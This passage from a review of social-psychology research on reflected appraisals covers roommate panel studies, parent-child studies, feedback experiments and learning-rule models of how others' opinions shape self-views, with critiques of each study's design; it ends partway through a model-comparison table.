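McNulty and Swann thought Study 2 had substantially replicated Study 1. That is fair for self-verification, since students' self-views predicted changes in their roommates' appraisals of academic and athletic ability in both studies.

Both studies measured academic ability, social skills, athletic ability, attractiveness and global worth, but none of these showed an appraisal effect in both. Study 2 found an appraisal effect only for academic ability, which had a coefficient of zero in Study 1. The average appraisal effect across the two studies, weighted by study size, is about 0.10 for academic ability and less than 0.05 for the other four. The corresponding self-verification effects are about 0.24 for academic and athletic ability and 0.18 for social skills. The researchers did not retest the personality traits, so the results for openness and conscientiousness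 come from Study 1 alone.

Study 2 also found an effect in the opposite direction to the one expected. Students whose roommates thought poorly of them as people in week 2 had *higher* self-esteem in week 12 than their earlier self-esteem predicted. The effect was significant even by a two-tailed test, and McNulty and Swann could not explain it.

In these studies, low appraisals appeared to lower self-views about as much as high ones raised them, whereas Manis had found that only flattering opinions had an influence. Students with a low opinion of themselves also led their roommates to share it. But each study had fewer than a hundred pairs, so these comparisons could have missed a small or moderate difference.

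McNulty and Swann sorted the pairs by who had moved toward whom, to see whether roommates who disagreed both shifted toward each other. On each attribute, both roommates did so in between 7 and 16 percent of pairs, and it was more common for only one to move. McNulty and Swann offered these figures only as a description, and chance movement makes them hard to interpret. For example, someone who gives a rating of 8 in a generous mood and a 7 ten weeks later will seem to have moved toward a roommate who gave a 6.

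### Why a small effect might matter

McNulty and Swann argued that even a tiny appraisal effect is important, because a roommate would be expected to have little influence on how a student sees herself. People seldom tell a roommate what they think of her, a student has 18 years of evidence about herself to weigh against ten weeks of her roommate's impressions, and the roommate is only one of many people in her life.

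Small effects can also build up. If every ten-week period followed the same pattern as the first in Study 1, and a roommate's opinion never changed, its effect on a student's view of her social skills would grow from 0.16 toward a limit of 0.16 / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.42. The 0.62 is the stability of self-views that McNulty and Swann found. Noise makes self-views look less stable than they are, which lowers the estimated limit, but it has probably also inflated the 0.16, which raises it.

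Adding up the effects of many people is harder. If the roommate thinks a student is awkward, the student's classmates may well think so too, and their behavior may already account for part of the 0.16. Multiplying that coefficient by the number of the student's acquaintances would then count the same influence several times.

The self-verification effects are similarly ambiguous. The term implies that students try to get others to see them as they see themselves. But a student arrives knowing her grades and athletic record, and her roommate knows neither. If the roommate learns them during the semester, her opinion will move toward the student's self-view even if the student does nothing to persuade her. The attributes fit this explanation fairly well, since the effects appeared for academic ability, athletic ability, social skills and extraversion, all of which a roommate can observe. Controlling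 for SAT scores and sports records weakens the explanation without ruling it out, because a student knows much more about her abilities than those measures capture.

### A failed test of the looking glass

None of the results so far involve perceived appraisals, which are central to the looking-glass idea. In week 12 of Study 2, McNulty and Swann also asked students how much of each ability they thought their roommate believed they had. Kinch's chain runs from others' appraisals to perceived appraisals to self-views. McNulty and Swann could test it properly only for academic ability, because roommates' appraisals had no positive effect on self-views of the other attributes.

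McNulty and Swann found evidence for the first link, from roommates' actual appraisals to the appraisals students perceived. Among students with the same initial view of their academic ability, those whose roommates had rated them higher later thought that their roommates rated them higher, with a coefficient of 0.17. Students' initial self-views predicted these guesses nearly twice as strongly, at 0.31, as one would expect if projection played a large part. For the second link, from perceived appraisals to self-views, the coefficient was only 0.08. Perceived appraisals did not significantly predict final self-views once McNulty and Swann controlled for initial self-views and actual appraisals.

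The path through perceived appraisals therefore has a strength of 0.17 × 0.08, or about 0.01, out of a total appraisal effect of 0.18. Almost all of the effect, if the appraisals caused it at all, reached the students' self-views by some other route. The single question about perceived appraisals was probably a noisy measure, but it would have to be very noisy to hide most of the effect.

McNulty and Swann suggested two other routes. One is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a roommate who thinks a student is bright asks her for help with essays, and the student discovers that she is good at giving it. The other is that the roommate conveys her opinion through remarks and expressions that affect the student without her noticing. In either case, the student's self-view would change even though she couldn't report what her roommate thinks.

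The results were reversed for the other abilities. Perceived appraisals predicted students' final self-views of their social skills (0.16), athletic ability (0.12) and attractiveness (0.28), but their roommates' actual appraisals had no effect. The roommates' actual appraisals of attractiveness also did not reliably predict the perceived ones.

McNulty and Swann's explanation draws on Kenny and DePaulo's finding that people know their general reputation better than any one person's opinion. A student who doesn't know what her roommate thinks of her looks may answer with what she supposes people in general think. Her answer would then stand in for the whole community's opinion, which may really have influenced her.

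A simpler explanation is projection, in which students assume that others see them as they see themselves. The students reported their perceived appraisals and their final self-views in the same session, so for perceived appraisals the two-wave panel was in effect a one-time study. Suppose a student starts going to the gym in October and by December thinks she looks better. If she assumes her roommate has noticed, she will report both a higher perceived appraisal and a higher self-view, and her September answers will predict neither. This would produce the same coefficients. Controlling for the first self-view removes only the projection of what students thought of themselves in week 2, so it would not remove the effect of this later change.

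### Knowledgeable roommates and higher-status spouses

In week 12, the students also said how much they thought their roommate knew about their standing on each attribute. McNulty and Swann expected a roommate's opinion to have more effect if the student thought the roommate was well informed. They found this for two of the five attributes, athletic ability and attractiveness, where appraisals had seemed to have no effect.

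The average combined two opposite patterns. Students' self-views moved toward their roommate's opinion if they thought her a good judge, and away from it if they thought her a poor one. Praise from a roommate they didn't find credible was therefore followed by a lower self-view. It is harder to explain why such praise would make a student think less of herself than why she might ignore it.

The order of events may again explain this, because students judged their roommates' knowledge at the end of the semester, after any change in their self-views. A student who has become more confident of her looks may conclude that a roommate who always admired them is a good judge and that one who never did is a poor judge. This would produce both patterns, including the puzzling one, even if neither roommate had influenced her. Students' ratings of their roommates' knowledge of their attractiveness did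 correlate at 0.48 with how attractive they thought their roommates found them, so the roommates they considered good judges tended to be those they thought judged them favorably. The explanation is less plausible for athletic ability, where the correlation was only 0.17. Asking students in week 2 about their roommates' knowledge would have settled the question.

Status is less open to this objection because a spouse's education, occupation and income don't depend on what the other spouse comes to believe. Stets and Burke describe a 1999 study of newly married couples that they carried out with Alicia Cast. The spouse with the higher status was more likely to influence both the other's self-view and the other's view of him or her.

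The roommate whose self-view shapes the other's appraisal also tends to be the one whose appraisal shapes the other's self-view. This may be why an earlier study by Felson found no self-verification, as children's self-views had little or no effect on what their parents thought of them. McNulty and Swann proposed that children's low status prevents them from changing their parents' minds, or that children are less sure of their self-views than adults and so defend them less. Roommates are roughly equal in status, so influence in both directions was at least possible.

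A spouse's status could affect the partner's self-view in several ways. One is a looking-glass process in which a surgeon's partner, for example, may defer to the surgeon's opinion because it seems better informed. Status would then be another form of perceived knowledge. Alternatively, the spouse who earns most of the money may decide where the couple lives and whose career comes first, and so actually make the other less accomplished, which is not a looking-glass process.

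### Self-esteem as a gauge of acceptance

One might expect other people's opinions to matter most for overall self-worth. *I Like Me If You Like Me* (2010) describes *sociometer theory*, which Mark Leary and colleagues proposed in the 1990s, as a pivotal account of how other people influence self-esteem. According to the theory, people have a fundamental need to belong, and self-esteem gauges how well they are meeting it. A fall in self-esteem warns them that others may soon reject them.

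As Wallace and Tice explain, the theory gives a reason why self-views should respond to perceived appraisals. A person's feelings about herself depend directly on how she thinks others feel about her, and even the prospect of a change in her acceptance can affect them. The theory also predicts that self-esteem will respond strongly to signs that someone has fallen below the minimum acceptance needed to belong, and that further signs of approval will add little for someone who already feels accepted.

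The roommates did not seem to follow this pattern. Whether they thought their roommate considered them a worthwhile person did not predict any change in their self-esteem over the semester (the coefficient was zero). Their roommate's actual opinion had no significant effect in the first study, and in the second its effect was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

These results are a weak test of the theory, however. In Study 2, students' self-esteem in week 2 correlated at 0.83 with their self-esteem in week 12, which left little change to explain. If self-esteem is a gauge of current conditions, its movements during one bad week would not show up in two measurements ten weeks apart. Roommates also generally thought well of each other, so few students were rated near the bottom of the range. And a student whose roommate dislikes her may have many other friends.

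The theory brings the hypothesis closer to Cooley's original version, which ended in a feeling such as pride or shame. A student can feel worthless after a snub without revising her estimate of how clever or athletic she is. If feelings depend on acceptance and beliefs about particular abilities depend on evidence, other people's opinions should affect self-esteem quickly but briefly, and have a slow, weak effect on the ratings that most panel studies collect.

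Bohrnstedt and Felson's one-time data on schoolchildren favored a model in which self-esteem affected perceived popularity, so a correlation between self-esteem and perceived acceptance need not mean that self-esteem tracks acceptance. Testing that theory in daily life would take many measurements of both, close enough together to detect changes in self-esteem as they happen.

### Parents and children

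Children may be more open to others' opinions than college students are, and several researchers have followed children over time. David Cole found in 1991 that appraisals by teachers and classmates influenced how competent children thought they were. McNulty and Swann note that he did not establish whether this influence worked through the children's perceptions of those appraisals.

Felson (1989), in *Parents and the Reflected Appraisal Process*, studied 338 children in grades four to eight and their parents. Over a year, children's self-views were affected both by what their parents actually thought of them and by what the children believed their parents thought. These influences were separate. According to *Parents' appraisals, reflected appraisals, and children's self-appraisals of sport competence* (Bois, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2005), controlling for the perceived opinions did not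 significantly reduce the effect of the parents' real ones. This held for schoolwork, athletics, looks and popularity. Children's perceptions of their parents' opinions were not very accurate and came partly from projection.

Felson concluded, much as Mead had, that children respond to what they think others in general think of them. He argued that nobody can establish the separate influence of a particular person, such as a mother. Children's beliefs about their mothers' and fathers' opinions were so similar that he combined them.

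Bois and colleagues thought Felson might have missed the chain because he had measured each quantity with a single question and had mixed younger children with older ones. They followed 147 sixth graders at two French schools through one school year. In September the children and their parents rated how good the children were at sport. In February the children estimated how good their mother and father thought they were. In June they rated themselves again. The researchers asked three questions for each rating and used a statistical model that reduces the effect of noise by estimating what the answers have in common. They also controlled for the children's first-term grade in physical education.

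This time the data supported all the links. Parents' September opinions predicted children's February beliefs about those opinions, with a coefficient of 0.52, and those beliefs predicted the children's June self-views, with a coefficient of 0.44. When Bois and colleagues left the children's beliefs out of the model, parents' opinions predicted June self-views with a coefficient of 0.26. When they included the beliefs, the direct effect fell to 0.01. The product of the coefficients for the two links is 0.23, so the children's beliefs could account for nearly the whole effect. The results were similar for boys and girls.

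The first link is far stronger than the 0.17 to 0.23 that McNulty and Swann found for roommates' ratings of academic, social and athletic ability. Parents drive their children to matches and watch them play, and may show more of what they think than a roommate would. But part of the difference arises because only the French estimate is corrected for noise. That estimate also rests on two parents who largely agreed. After the correction, mothers' and fathers' opinions correlated at 0.79, and the children's beliefs about those opinions correlated at 0.99. The children knew how their parents, as a pair, saw them, which is closer to knowing their general reputation than to knowing one particular person's opinion.

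Bois and colleagues described their study as the first to demonstrate every step of the process in a natural setting. They listed three studies of adults that had supported the process, including a feedback study by Jussim and colleagues. The result from Bois and colleagues is the best evidence for the process from everyday life, but their design has two gaps.

The study measured perceived appraisals only in February. The coefficient of 0.52 therefore shows that children knew something about their parents' opinions that they couldn't have inferred from their own September self-views. It doesn't show that the parents' opinions changed the children's beliefs during the year, since the children may already have held those beliefs in September.

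The other, more serious gap is that nobody asked the children in February how good they thought *they* were. Suppose a girl joins a handball club in October and discovers a talent that her parents had spotted years before. By February she thinks more highly of her ability and assumes that her parents do too, and she still thinks so in June. Her February answer about her parents would then predict her June self-view, and her parents' September opinion would seem to have influenced her, although she had learned about her talent by playing. Bois and colleagues argued that projection could not explain their result because they had controlled for the September self-views, but that control can't remove the projection of a self-view that changed between September and February. The grade in physical education might capture some of the girl's improvement, but it depended on a limited range of activities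 and did not significantly predict the children's perceived appraisals or their later self-views.

A panel study could close both gaps by measuring all three quantities on all three occasions. It could then test whether parents' opinions in September predict a *change* in perceived appraisals by February, and whether perceived appraisals in February predict a change in self-views by June. Even so, a girl who hears a coach's praise in March might revise both her opinion of herself and her idea of what her parents think, at different speeds. To rule that out, a researcher has to control what feedback each girl hears.

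## Experiments that give people feedback about themselves

In 1960 Richard Videbeck asked thirty students, whose instructors considered them good speakers, to rate themselves on a list of qualities and then read poems aloud to a visiting expert. The expert praised half of them and criticized the other half. Videbeck had assigned the students to these groups at random, so the remarks did not depend on how well they read. When the students rated themselves again, those who had heard praise gave themselves higher ratings than before, and those who had heard criticism gave themselves lower ones.

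In most feedback experiments, people rate themselves, receive a randomly assigned verdict, and then rate themselves again. Martin Maehr and colleagues repeated the procedure in 1962 with boys who performed physical exercises in front of an expert, and got much the same result. Spencer (1976), in *Situation Specific Self-Esteem and Behavior*, cites this study and a later one by Haas and Maehr as evidence that when people change their opinion of themselves on one task, the change carries over to another.

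These experiments had only 15 students in each group, so two groups had to differ by about three-quarters of a standard deviation for the difference to be statistically significant. Studies this small miss many modest effects and overestimate the ones they detect, so the repetition is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Criticism moved Videbeck's students further than praise did, but they were good speakers, and criticism was probably further from what they already thought of themselves. Later researchers dealt with this by fitting the feedback to each person's first rating. They also added a group that received no feedback, because second ratings can drift for other reasons. With both precautions, it is possible to work out how much of a correction people accept:

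share accepted = (change in self-rating − change without feedback) / (feedback − first self-rating)

Suppose Nadia rates her clarity at 8, an assessor rates it at 5, and she then lowers her rating to 7. If trainees who get no feedback don't change their ratings, the feedback has moved her a third of the way to the assessor's rating.

### Whether participants are only complying

A student who has just heard an expert call his reading poor may rate himself lower on the next form to avoid looking conceited, while still thinking as well of himself as before. People readily adjust what they say about themselves to suit the people they are with. Tulips (1977), in *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*, recounts an experiment by Gergen and Wishnov in which people described themselves more favorably to a boastful partner and more modestly to a humble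 one.

O'Brien (1975), in *Situational and trait determinants of self concept change*, designed an experiment to separate modesty from a real change of mind. The 185 women in his analysis rated their "clinical and social sensitivity," a supposed skill at understanding and handling complicated social situations, on a 90-point scale, and then took a bogus test of it. In a second session, some women read an assessment that placed them 15 points above their own rating, some read one 15 points below it, and the rest received none. The experimenter did not know which assessment each woman had.

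Half of the women also knew that they would soon take another test and hear the results face to face, which gave them a reason not to claim too much. The table shows how far the women's next self-ratings moved toward the feedback, compared with those of the women who received none. The percentages give this shift as a share of the 15-point correction.

| Situation | Rise after praise | Fall after criticism |
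|---|---|---|
| No further test expected | 7.8 points (52%) | 2.9 points (19%) |
| Further test expected | 3.9 points (26%) | 5.5 points (37%) |

The women seem to have accepted praise more readily than criticism when they expected no further test, and criticism more readily than praise when they expected one. Eagly and Acksen had reported a similar reversal in 1971, but in O'Brien's data it was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

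O'Brien then staged a failure of the video machine a minute into the new test. The experimenter called off the session and asked the women to fill in some questionnaires, supposedly left over from another study, which included another self-rating. If the women had only been acting modest, the difference between the two rows of the table should have disappeared once no test was coming. O'Brien found no sign that it did, but he had barely detected the difference in the first place, so its disappearance would have been hard to detect. His analysis also compared the rise after praise with the fall after criticism, so it did not test whether the overall gap between praised and criticized women, about ten points, remained after the supposed end of the experiment.

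In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, gave them false scores, and then explained that the scores had been fixed in advance. People given high scores still thought they were better at the task than people given low ones did. Someone who only wanted to please the experimenter would have no reason to stand by a score the experimenter had just withdrawn. However, the feedback was a score rather than a person's opinion, so the experiment is better evidence that feedback in general changes how people see themselves than that other people's opinions do.

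Feedback that people take to heart can also shift their self-descriptions in the opposite direction. In *Self-Symbolizing and the Neglect of Others' Perspectives*, Gollwitzer and Wicklund (1985) told some career-minded women that their personalities resembled those of successful professional women, and told others that theirs did not. A second experimenter then paired one woman from each group and asked both to call out their professional strengths, recording only whoever spoke first. The women who had been told they were unsuited to a career dominated these exchanges, but not when the topic was their qualities as future mothers. Counting their claims alone might therefore give the false impression that criticism had raised their opinion of themselves.

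Compliance therefore leads studies to overestimate the effect of feedback, while this kind of compensation leads them to underestimate it. Observing behavior that participants haven't been asked to describe is more useful than giving them another questionnaire.

### Credible judges and large disagreements

In *The effect of dissonant persuasive communications upon changes in a self-referring attitude* (Bergin, 1962), students rated their own masculinity and then learned of a rating that disagreed with theirs. Bergin varied the size of the disagreement and whether the rating came from an apparent expert or a source with little authority. Larger disagreements produced larger changes in students' self-ratings when the source was credible, but students changed little when it was not, even if the disagreement was large.

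When a judge's rating differs from their own, people draw conclusions about the judge as well as about themselves. Nadia may be alarmed if an experienced assessor gives her a 3 for clarity, but if a passing visitor gives her the same score, she may decide that the visitor wasn't listening.

A 1976 extension of Bergin's experiment varied the credibility of both the adviser and the setting. It assigned 60 male students to the four combinations of more and less credible advisers and settings, and compared them with 30 who had no interview. Both kinds of credibility increased the change in self-rated masculinity, the adviser's more than the setting's. Men who met a credible adviser tended to change in the direction of his feedback, whether he called them more or less masculine than they thought. Men who met a less credible adviser in a credible setting tended to change only if he called them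 more masculine. Feedback apparently required less credibility to change self-ratings when it was flattering than when it was critical. Each condition had only about 15 men, and fewer once they are divided by the direction of the feedback, so this pattern needs to be replicated.

How credible people find feedback depends on its content as well as on the judge. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, cite several studies in which people considered feedback more accurate and credible when it agreed with their self-views. O'Brien's participants showed a related bias. Women who had been criticized rated the test at 13 on a scale from −20 to 40, compared with 20 for those who had been praised and 19 for those who had received no feedback. O'Brien concluded that criticism had led the women to devalue the test, but praise had not led them to overvalue it.

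In *Consistency over flattery*, Ayduk cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Kwang and Swann which found that people judge the accuracy of feedback largely by whether it fits their self-views, while their feelings about it depend mostly on whether it is favorable. Nadia could be delighted by a compliment on her teaching without believing it. She would then feel the pride Cooley describes, even though her self-view had not changed. Ayduk thinks the conclusion about feelings may be premature, because the research relied on what people consciously reported.

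### Agreement among others, and certainty

In 1963 Carl Backman, Paul Secord and Jerry Peirce tested whether a self-view is harder to change when other people support it. Students described themselves and said how they thought several people close to them would describe them. They then received a false personality assessment that contradicted their self-views on some traits. Their self-views changed less on traits where they believed these people agreed about what they were like.

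This fits Mead's idea that a self-view rests on the attitudes of a whole group, so that one dissenting opinion has little effect. But the researchers could not randomly assign how much agreement students perceived, so they had to use traits on which students already perceived more or less of it. Kenny and DePaulo's work suggests that a student who is sure he is orderly will probably assume that all his friends find him orderly. His certainty could therefore produce both the perceived agreement and the resistance to the assessment.

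In 1984, William Swann and Robin Ely ran an experiment in which people met partners who had mistaken views of how extraverted they were, as Kaufman (1989) explains in *Toward a Resolution of Self-Enhancement and Self-Consistency Processes*. People who considered themselves extraverts met partners who expected introverts, and people who considered themselves introverts met partners who expected extraverts. They behaved in line with their self-views unless they were unsure of those views and the partner was sure of the mistaken one.

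That experiment measured behavior, so it shows when people resist being treated as a different kind of person, but it doesn't directly show when they change their minds about themselves. Participants also differed in certainty before the experiment began. People who are sure they are extraverts may have better evidence for it, or may be more extreme extraverts, who would find it harder to act shy.

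### A chance to argue back

People usually respond when they are told something false about themselves. In 1982, Swann and Craig Hill tested the effect of responding, with people who saw themselves as either dominant or submissive. A confederate, someone secretly working for the researchers, told them that they seemed to be the opposite. Only some of them could then interact with the confederate again. Swann and Hill report that those who had a chance to discredit the feedback through their behavior did so, and that their self-ratings then changed very little.

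Videbeck's students heard the expert and then filled in the form, with no chance to counter the assessment by performing differently. If an assessor calls Nadia muddled and she can respond by giving a particularly clear lesson the next day, the remark may change her self-view less than a laboratory experiment would suggest.

Kaufman used a similar procedure but first told participants that one of the two traits, dominance or submissiveness, was more desirable. People moved toward the desirable trait in both their behavior and their self-ratings, whatever they had thought of themselves at the start. This suggests that resistance to feedback depends on what people stand to gain by changing. The result is compatible with Swann and Hill's, since they had not told anyone which trait was better.

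Self-ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of the person. Kaufman describes an experiment by Kunda and Sanitioso in which people who learned that extraversion predicts success came to see themselves as more extraverted, and those who learned the same about introversion came to see themselves as more introverted. Nobody had told either group how extraverted or introverted they were. A feedback experiment that praises one trait and criticizes its opposite could produce some of its effect this way.

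### Opinion or evidence

An expert's assessment tells people what the expert thinks of them, but it is also evidence about what they are like. Only the influence of the expert's opinion counts as a looking-glass effect. In the 1975 experiment by Robert Wyer and colleagues, feedback changed what women believed an observer thought of them but not how they saw themselves. Lee Jussim and colleagues found a closer connection between the two in their 1992 experiments. Feedback affected what participants believed the evaluator thought of them, and those beliefs predicted how participants saw themselves, so their interpretation of the feedback mattered as well as what the evaluator had said.

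Random assignment doesn't settle this last step. Jussim and colleagues controlled the feedback that people heard, but not the beliefs they formed from it. A participant might have decided from the feedback that she was bad at the task and assumed that the evaluator agreed. Her answers about herself and about the evaluator's opinion would then match because she had projected her own view onto the evaluator. The same problem weakened the study of French schoolchildren, and it arises in an experiment when the researcher asks *how* the feedback worked.

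A better test would change the judge's opinion while holding the other evidence constant. Spencer came close to this with an experiment in which 108 men tried to keep a pointer on a moving target. A confederate posing as an expert then praised or criticized each man, and the experimenter showed the man figures that placed him above, level with or below other men. The expert's opinion changed how the men felt about their performance if the figures placed them below the others, but made little difference otherwise.

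The figures mattered only if the men believed that someone had collected them carefully, so the men were weighing evidence rather than just absorbing what they heard. However, Spencer had not predicted the result about the expert, and his design put nine men in each of 12 conditions. An expert's opinion is also itself evidence of skill, even when a table of scores is available.

### Judges who know nothing about the person

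The effect of someone's opinion is easier to isolate when that person has no information to offer. In 2005 Stacey Sinclair and colleagues studied people from stereotyped groups who were about to interact with someone. Some participants believed this person accepted the stereotype, and others believed the person did not. The person had never seen them do anything, so the supposed opinion gave them no new information about their abilities. Participants' self-views moved toward that opinion only when they had reason to want to get along with the person.

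This is good support for the weak claim, because the imagined opinion changed while the evidence about the participants stayed the same. But wanting to get along with a partner also gives people a reason to say what the partner wants to hear, so the compliance objection is strongest here. A later experiment that Wallace and Tice describe is harder to explain as compliance. Women met an experimenter whose T-shirt promoted tolerance of different body sizes. When they met the same experimenter a week later, this time in a plain shirt, their self-esteem was higher than it would otherwise have been. The experiment affected a passing feeling about themselves, which is what Cooley described, rather than a settled belief.

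Disapproval can affect how people judge themselves even when the person disapproving isn't present. In 1990 Mark Baldwin and colleagues flashed pictures of disapproving authority figures at participants too briefly for them to notice. Graduate students thought less of their own research ideas after being shown their scowling department chair, and Catholic women who had read a sexual passage thought less of themselves after being shown a disapproving Pope. Wallace and Tice cite these experiments to show that people incorporate perceived appraisals into their self-concept mostly automatically.

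Baldwin's experiments are too weak to support that conclusion. The first had fewer than 20 participants and the second fewer than 50. Researchers have since repeated other well-known priming experiments with much larger samples, and many of the effects have shrunk or disappeared. Baldwin's findings are a reason to run the experiment again, but the weak claim doesn't depend on them.

### From behavior to self-view

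Playing a part in front of an audience can also change how people see themselves. In 1992 Dianne Tice asked students to present themselves as, for example, outgoing or reserved, either anonymously or in front of someone who knew who they were. The public group later described themselves as more like the part they had played than the anonymous group did. In one experiment, Tice also observed how the students then behaved toward a stranger, and the public performance had a larger effect on their behavior too. This kind of evidence is needed to answer the compliance objection, because it doesn't rely on the students' ratings.

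Wallace and Tice cite two other studies, by Schlenker and colleagues in 1994 and Kelly and Rodriguez in 2006, in which people were also more likely to internalize behavior that others had observed. They suggest a looking-glass explanation, in which people know, or at least assume, that observers treat behavior as a sign of lasting personal qualities. A student who has just acted outgoing may therefore think the observer sees her as outgoing, and adjust her view of herself to match.

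Other explanations are less social. Performing for a real person may take more effort, and people may remember it better. A public statement is also harder to dismiss as meaningless, because taking it back would look inconsistent. An experimenter could separate these explanations from the social one by telling the audience that the student was following instructions. The performance would be just as public, but the audience would have no reason to think the student was outgoing.

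Anita Kelly has applied a similar idea to psychotherapy. Wallace and Tice report her view that clients who keep some shameful secrets can more easily believe that their therapist thinks well of them, and that this may offset the disadvantages of holding back. By choosing what to reveal, clients help create the favorable opinion of themselves that they then adopt.

### Telling children that they are tidy

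In 1975 Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen compared two ways of getting fifth graders to stop littering. Adults repeatedly told the pupils in one class that they were neat and tidy people. They told the pupils in a second class that they *should* be neat and tidy, and left a third class alone. The first class became considerably tidier than the second.

Miller and colleagues suggested that a teacher who urges children to be tidy implies that they aren't, whereas calling them tidy gives them credit for it and doesn't sound like an attempt to change them. If this explanation is right, children respond to what the teacher seems to think of them as well as to the instruction.

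The experiment had one class in each condition, so it effectively had only three independent cases. One popular, tidy pupil could have influenced a whole class. Littering is also a measure of behavior, not of how pupils see themselves. A class with a public reputation for tidiness may try to live up to it even if no pupil privately believes it. Wallace and Tice make a similar distinction. Accounts of the self-fulfilling prophecy usually assume that people internalize an expectation before they act on it, whereas research on stereotype threat finds that a negative stereotype can harm people's performance even if they reject it.

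Their second study, on arithmetic, partly addressed these concerns because it measured self-esteem as well as test results. Second graders who repeatedly heard that they were good at arithmetic, or working hard at it, improved more than those who heard that they should be. But children who were simply rewarded for solving problems also did well. Attribution worked better than exhortation in both studies, but neither study showed that it works better than every alternative.

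### From the laboratory to ordinary life

The weak claim is well supported. In experiments with different tasks, judges and attributes, researchers have changed what people say about themselves by changing what others appear to think of them, and some of the effects also appeared in behavior. No single experiment rules out all three of compliance, new evidence and a wish to look good, but an explanation that could account for one result generally can't account for another.

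These experiments don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory, because experimenters create the conditions that make it most likely. They give people an explicit verdict, from someone who seems to have authority, on a quality those people have seldom had reason to measure. Few of O'Brien's participants can have had firm views about their "clinical and social sensitivity." They then answered within minutes, before they could ask a friend or prove the verdict wrong.

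O'Brien's selection of participants also made an effect more likely. He began with 300 women and analyzed 185. He excluded 62 because their first self-ratings were too high for him to give feedback 15 points higher, and 21 because they doubted the cover story. His results therefore describe women whose self-ratings could rise or fall and who believed what they were told. They may not apply to people who think very highly of themselves or distrust their judges, and such people are common outside the study.

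Outside the laboratory, people also choose much of the feedback they receive. Swann and colleagues let women pick which questions about themselves a computer would answer. From each set of six, three inviting a favorable answer and three an unfavorable one, the women picked two. They chose an average of 1.30 favorable and 0.70 unfavorable questions about the quality they considered their best, but 0.75 favorable and 1.25 unfavorable questions about their worst. They also much preferred to hear about their best quality. Someone who chooses feedback this way will mostly hear what she already believes, so her self-view will stay the same, even if she would readily have changed it had a researcher assigned her different feedback.

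The small and inconsistent effects among college roommates are what one would expect if people can be influenced in this way but seldom are, or if they are often influenced but only slightly each time. An experiment that gives feedback only once can't distinguish the two. Wallace and Tice point out that most experiments test one part of the reflected appraisal cycle, and that the whole cycle may behave differently from the sum of its parts. The effect of a remark that lowers Nadia's self-rating by a third of a point could fade by the weekend, or the remark could make her hesitant in her next lesson and so lead to another like it.

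## Learning models and brain imaging of social feedback

Outside the laboratory, feedback comes in a series. Nadia hears one assessor's verdict in October and another's in November, and the first affects what she expects from the second. To study such a series, researchers usually borrow a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain how animals learn what to expect. The *prediction error* is the gap between the feedback a person receives and the feedback she expected. Her expectation then moves toward the feedback by a fraction of that error, the *learning rate*:

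new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (feedback − old expectation)

Suppose Nadia expects assessors to give her a 6 for clarity, and her learning rate is 0.3. The first assessor gives her an 8. The error is 2, so her expectation rises by 0.6. The table shows her expectation over three lessons, first with a learning rate of 0.3 for all feedback, then with a lower rate of 0.1 for feedback that is worse than she expected.

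| Lesson | Feedback | Expectation, one rate (0.3) | Expectation, two rates (0.3 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | – | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| First | 8 | 6.60 | 6.60 |
| Second | 4 | 5.82 | 6.34 |
| Third | 8 | 6.47 | 6.84 |

If 8s and 4s keep arriving equally often, the single rate keeps her expectation close to 6, their average. With two rates, her expectation stays around 7, a point too optimistic. At that level, an 8 raises it by 0.3 × 1 and a 4 lowers it by 0.1 × 3, so the two cancel out.

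The rule describes what Nadia expects others to say, which is a perceived appraisal and not a self-view. To apply the rule to self-views, researchers have to assume how the two are connected, and their assumptions differ.

### Self-ratings after a board game

In 2012 Christoph Korn and colleagues measured how far people revise their self-ratings after a single correction, without fitting a learning model. Groups of five strangers played Monopoly for 75 minutes, then rated three of the other players on 80 traits, such as "polite" and "aggressive". The next day, 27 German participants lay in a brain scanner and rated themselves on each trait from 1 to 8. After each answer they saw a computer-generated rating, which they believed was the average from three of the players. *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits* (Korn, Fan and colleagues, 2014) later reported the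 same data alongside three new groups.

When the participants rated themselves again, they had moved 29 percent of the way toward feedback more flattering than their own rating, but only 8 percent of the way toward less flattering feedback. Forgetting doesn't explain the difference, because in a memory test they recalled the unflattering ratings slightly more accurately than the flattering ones.

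The participants also rated one of the other players before and after seeing feedback about that person. Their ratings moved 31 percent of the way toward flattering feedback and 14 percent toward unflattering feedback, which means that much of the bias did not come from protecting their own self-image. Perhaps people are reluctant to think badly of someone after a pleasant hour together.

An upward drift in the second ratings could also produce this pattern. Suppose people move 18.5 percent of the way toward any feedback, and their second ratings also rise by 10.5 percent of the typical gap regardless of what they hear. The two changes add up to 29 percent after good news and partly cancel after bad news, leaving 8 percent. Korn and colleagues gave feedback on every trait, so they couldn't measure drift on traits without feedback. On five or six traits per person, the feedback matched the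 self-rating exactly, but they left those traits out of the analysis.

The full study had 104 German and Chinese participants, some tested in Berlin and some in Beijing. All four groups moved further toward flattering feedback. The Chinese participants moved further toward feedback overall, as Suh's conclusion about East Asians would predict. But the difference was small, and the two groups in Beijing did not differ significantly.

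### Traits that other traits depend on

Korn's measure treats each trait separately, but a student who accepts that she is less friendly than she thought may also have to reconsider whether she is warm or sociable. In *Learning About the Self* (2022), Jacob Elder, Tyler Davis and Brent Hughes combined the learning rule with a map of how traits depend on each other. They tested this model on 46 university students. The students learned from positive feedback, largely dismissed negative feedback, and changed their self-ratings less on traits with more implications for other traits.

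In *A Fluid Self-Concept*, Elder, Davis and Hughes (2023) describe repeating the task with another 46 students in a scanner. To draw the map, they had asked 178 other people which traits a given trait depends on. If more than a quarter agreed that being witty depends on being outgoing, for example, an arrow linked the two. The students gave a recorded interview and came back about a week later, believing that members of the university's admissions committee had watched it. They rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 148 positive traits and saw the committee's supposed rating after each answer. Then they rated themselves on all the traits again.

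Elder and colleagues compared six versions of the learning rule. The table gives each version's score on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better. A closer fit to the students' answers lowers the score, and each extra adjustable quantity raises it.

| Version of the rule | AIC |
|---|---|
| One learning rate, five separate groups of traits | 5,711 |
| Separate rates for good and bad news | 4,939 |
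| As above, with feedback spreading to all connected traits | 4,390 |
| Spreading only to traits that depend on the one rated | 4,409 |
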